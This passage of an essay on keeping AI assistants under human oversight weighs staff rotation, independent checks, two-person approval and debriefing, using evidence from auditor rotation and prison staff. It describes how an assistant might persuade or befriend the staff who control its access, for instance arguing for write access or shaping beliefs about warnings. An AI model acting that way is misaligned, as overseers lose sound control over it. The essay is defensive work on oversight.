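Changing the audit firm seems to affect what auditors report more than changing the partner does. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*, examined 6,103 annual reports from 29 European countries. Auditors there must publish the matters they considered most significant, and on average 21% of these were new each year. A new audit firm raised that share by 18.2 percentage points and a new partner by 2.9. One likely reason is that partners in the same firm share methods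 and staff.

However, a different list of concerns isn't necessarily better. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* measured audit quality using companies' reported earnings and found that quality seemed to improve with a new partner. It attributed any benefit from Italy's double rotation rule mainly to the change of partner. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things.

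New auditors also know less about the client. Gipper and colleagues found that in the first year after a change of audit firm, auditors were more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's controls, but the US regulator was also more likely to find faults in the audit. Companies that change auditors may already be in trouble, which could explain some of both results. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower-quality audits under Italian partners whose terms were short because a nine-year limit on the firm overlapped with a seven-year limit on the partner. They had predicted this because a partner who will soon leave has less reason to learn about the client, and may not receive enough of the previous partner's unwritten knowledge.

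The European results suggest that if the engineer's company replaces her with someone from her own team, that person may ask much the same questions, using the same tests and dashboards. Someone from another department or an outside organisation would be more likely to ask new ones. But the comparison with auditing also has limits, because an auditor can leave a client completely, and a client's managers haven't practised their explanations on thousands of other auditors.

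### Bonds between prison staff and prisoners

Prison officers, like staff who supervise an AI system, have power over someone they also talk to every day. Research on prison officers concentrates on serious misconduct. Evans, Smyth and Worthington (2025), in *What aspects of staff, prisoner and systemic attributes have been found to ...*, reviewed 12 US studies of sexual relationships between staff and prisoners. They discuss the ideas that long periods together can blur the boundary between staff and prisoners and that serious violations often start with smaller ones, but these are mostly hypotheses. Eight of the studies were purely qualitative, so they can't measure how much each extra month of contact raises the risk.

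Correctional officers learn in training to keep a professional distance, but *Preventing Fatal Attractions* (Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen, 2010) reports that inmates who are good at manipulating staff still compromise some officers. Small exceptions to that distance can have serious consequences. For example, *Professional Boundaries in Corrections* notes that an inmate could use an employee's personal disclosures to threaten the employee's family.

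Good relationships between officers and prisoners also help keep a prison safe. Evans and colleagues cite research in which these relationships reduced prisoner misconduct, so rotating officers too often could make a prison less safe. Similarly, an engineer who knows an AI assistant well may notice when its replies become unusual.

I would not apply much more than this from prisons to AI. A prisoner has obvious reasons to want an officer's help, while an assistant may have no goal beyond the task. One AI system can build relationships with all the staff at once, which a prisoner can't do. Prisons also forbid personal relationships with inmates, whereas an AI company usually wants its staff to use the assistant as much as possible.

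### Objections to rotation

Rotation can remove the expertise that best helps staff catch errors, especially if a novice replaces an experienced engineer. Handovers also take time. If each one takes two weeks of one person's work, handovers use up about 8% of the job's time with six-month postings and nearly half with one-month postings. U4 adds that people who move involuntarily, or without a promotion, are less satisfied.

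The company could avoid much of this by keeping the engineer in her job but passing authority over the assistant's access to a different colleague every few months. That colleague needs to understand the system well enough to judge the evidence, but doesn't need to know every bug.

A newcomer may also miss slow change. Suppose the assistant mentions doubts in 20% of its replies in January and 5% in December. Someone who arrives in November will think 5% is normal. The engineer might have noticed the fall, though she might equally have got used to it. Running the same tests every month and keeping the results would reveal the fall without relying on anyone's memory. Tests cover only what somebody thought to measure, so the company could also ask former team members to read a sample of recent work once a year.

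Handover notes can pass the previous person's view on to their replacement. If the engineer writes that the access warnings are mostly false alarms, her replacement may stop reading them on his first day. Erasing the assistant's memory wouldn't prevent this, because the note goes to him directly. Auditors face a similar problem. Gipper and colleagues found signs that new partners at large clients shadow the outgoing partner before taking over. This saves time later, but Federsel suggests that it may also keep the new partner from taking a fresh look.

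The replacement could read the test results and incident records and write down his own assessment before reading the engineer's opinions. He should learn about known dangers immediately, since making him rediscover a serious fault would be reckless. The engineer therefore needs to separate facts from opinions in the notes, which takes some extra time.

A team of three may have nobody to rotate in, especially if all three use the assistant every day. It could borrow someone from another team for the few decisions that matter most. In a very small company, that person may have to come from outside, which adds costs and creates confidentiality problems. This is closer to an independent check than to rotation, and it is probably the better option for a small team.

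### Independent checks, second approvals and debriefing

An independent checker judges a decision from the evidence without having discussed it with the system. If the engineer recommended giving the assistant write access, the checker would look at the test results, the record of errors and a sample of changes that she chose herself. She would write down her conclusion before reading the engineer's recommendation. She should not read the assistant's case for access, since even a single message can be persuasive. She will still see some of its writing, because the code contains its comments.

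This deals with the main weakness of rotation, because the system never talks to her and so can't use its skill on her. But her lack of contact also means she may misread a test that anyone on the project would understand, so she needs to be able to question the engineer after reaching a first view.

Auditing uses a similar check. The EU requires a quality reviewer who takes no part in the audit. The studies of rotation don't compare audits with and without a reviewer, so they can't show how many errors reviewers catch, but they do give an idea of how much time reviewing takes. In the US data from Gipper and colleagues, the median review partner spent 51 hours on an audit, about 17% of the lead partner's 293. At that ratio, the engineer's 250 hours with the assistant would call for about 44 hours of checking. Review partners also spent fewer hours the longer they had been in the role. They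 may have become more efficient or less careful, so it makes sense to rotate the checkers too, as most EU countries require for audits.

Under two-person approval, nobody can grant a request alone. If the six people in the earlier example worked as three pairs, and each person still had an independent 1 in 10 chance of agreeing, the chance of the access being granted would fall from 47% to 3%. But the two decisions in each pair are unlikely to be independent. Both people may have heard the same argument from the same assistant, and the second may sign because the first has, much as Yuu's agreement swayed people in the nutrition experiment.

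Requiring a second person's approval also helps little if neither person looks carefully. Two of the Claude Code testers described earlier, deciding independently, would have stopped the dangerous command only about 25% of the time. None of the experiments discussed here tested two-person approval of an AI system's requests, so these figures are only illustrative.

The extra time needed depends on how many decisions the rule covers. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes a month, checking every change a second time would take another 83 hours, while checking only the ten critical ones again would take 50 minutes. The two people should each record their answer before seeing the other's.

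A debriefing at the end of a long posting could find beliefs that the engineer got from the assistant and never checked. A colleague could go through her main decisions and ask what she based each one on, rather than asking whether the assistant influenced her. If she says that a group of warnings is harmless, and her only source is an explanation the assistant gave in March, somebody can test that explanation.

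The best evidence for debriefing staff is indirect, and comes from correcting conspiracy beliefs immediately after an AI had created them. In a debriefing after six months, the interviewer would first have to find the errors. A two-hour interview between two people would take four staff hours, plus time for the tests.

| Practice | Closest evidence | Main weakness | Staff time in these examples |
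|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation every six months | Bribery experiments support it, but audit results are mixed | The same system meets the replacement | Two weeks per handover |
| Independent check | Audits use it, but without a comparison group | The checker may lack context | 44 hours in six months |
| Two-person approval | No direct test | The second person may follow the first | 50 minutes a month for ten critical changes |
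| Debriefing | Correction of false beliefs in a single sitting | It finds only beliefs that somebody questions | Four hours per posting, plus tests |

If the company can use only one of these for a major decision, I would choose the independent check. It protects against persuasion, attachment and misplaced trust, and the engineer can keep her job and her knowledge of the system. Two-person approval suits smaller decisions that come up too often for a full review, such as changes to who can read customer data. Rotation makes more sense over years than months, mainly to stop one person from becoming the only one who understands the system. A debriefing is easy enough to add whenever someone leaves a long posting, and the next independent checker could use its findings to decide where to look.
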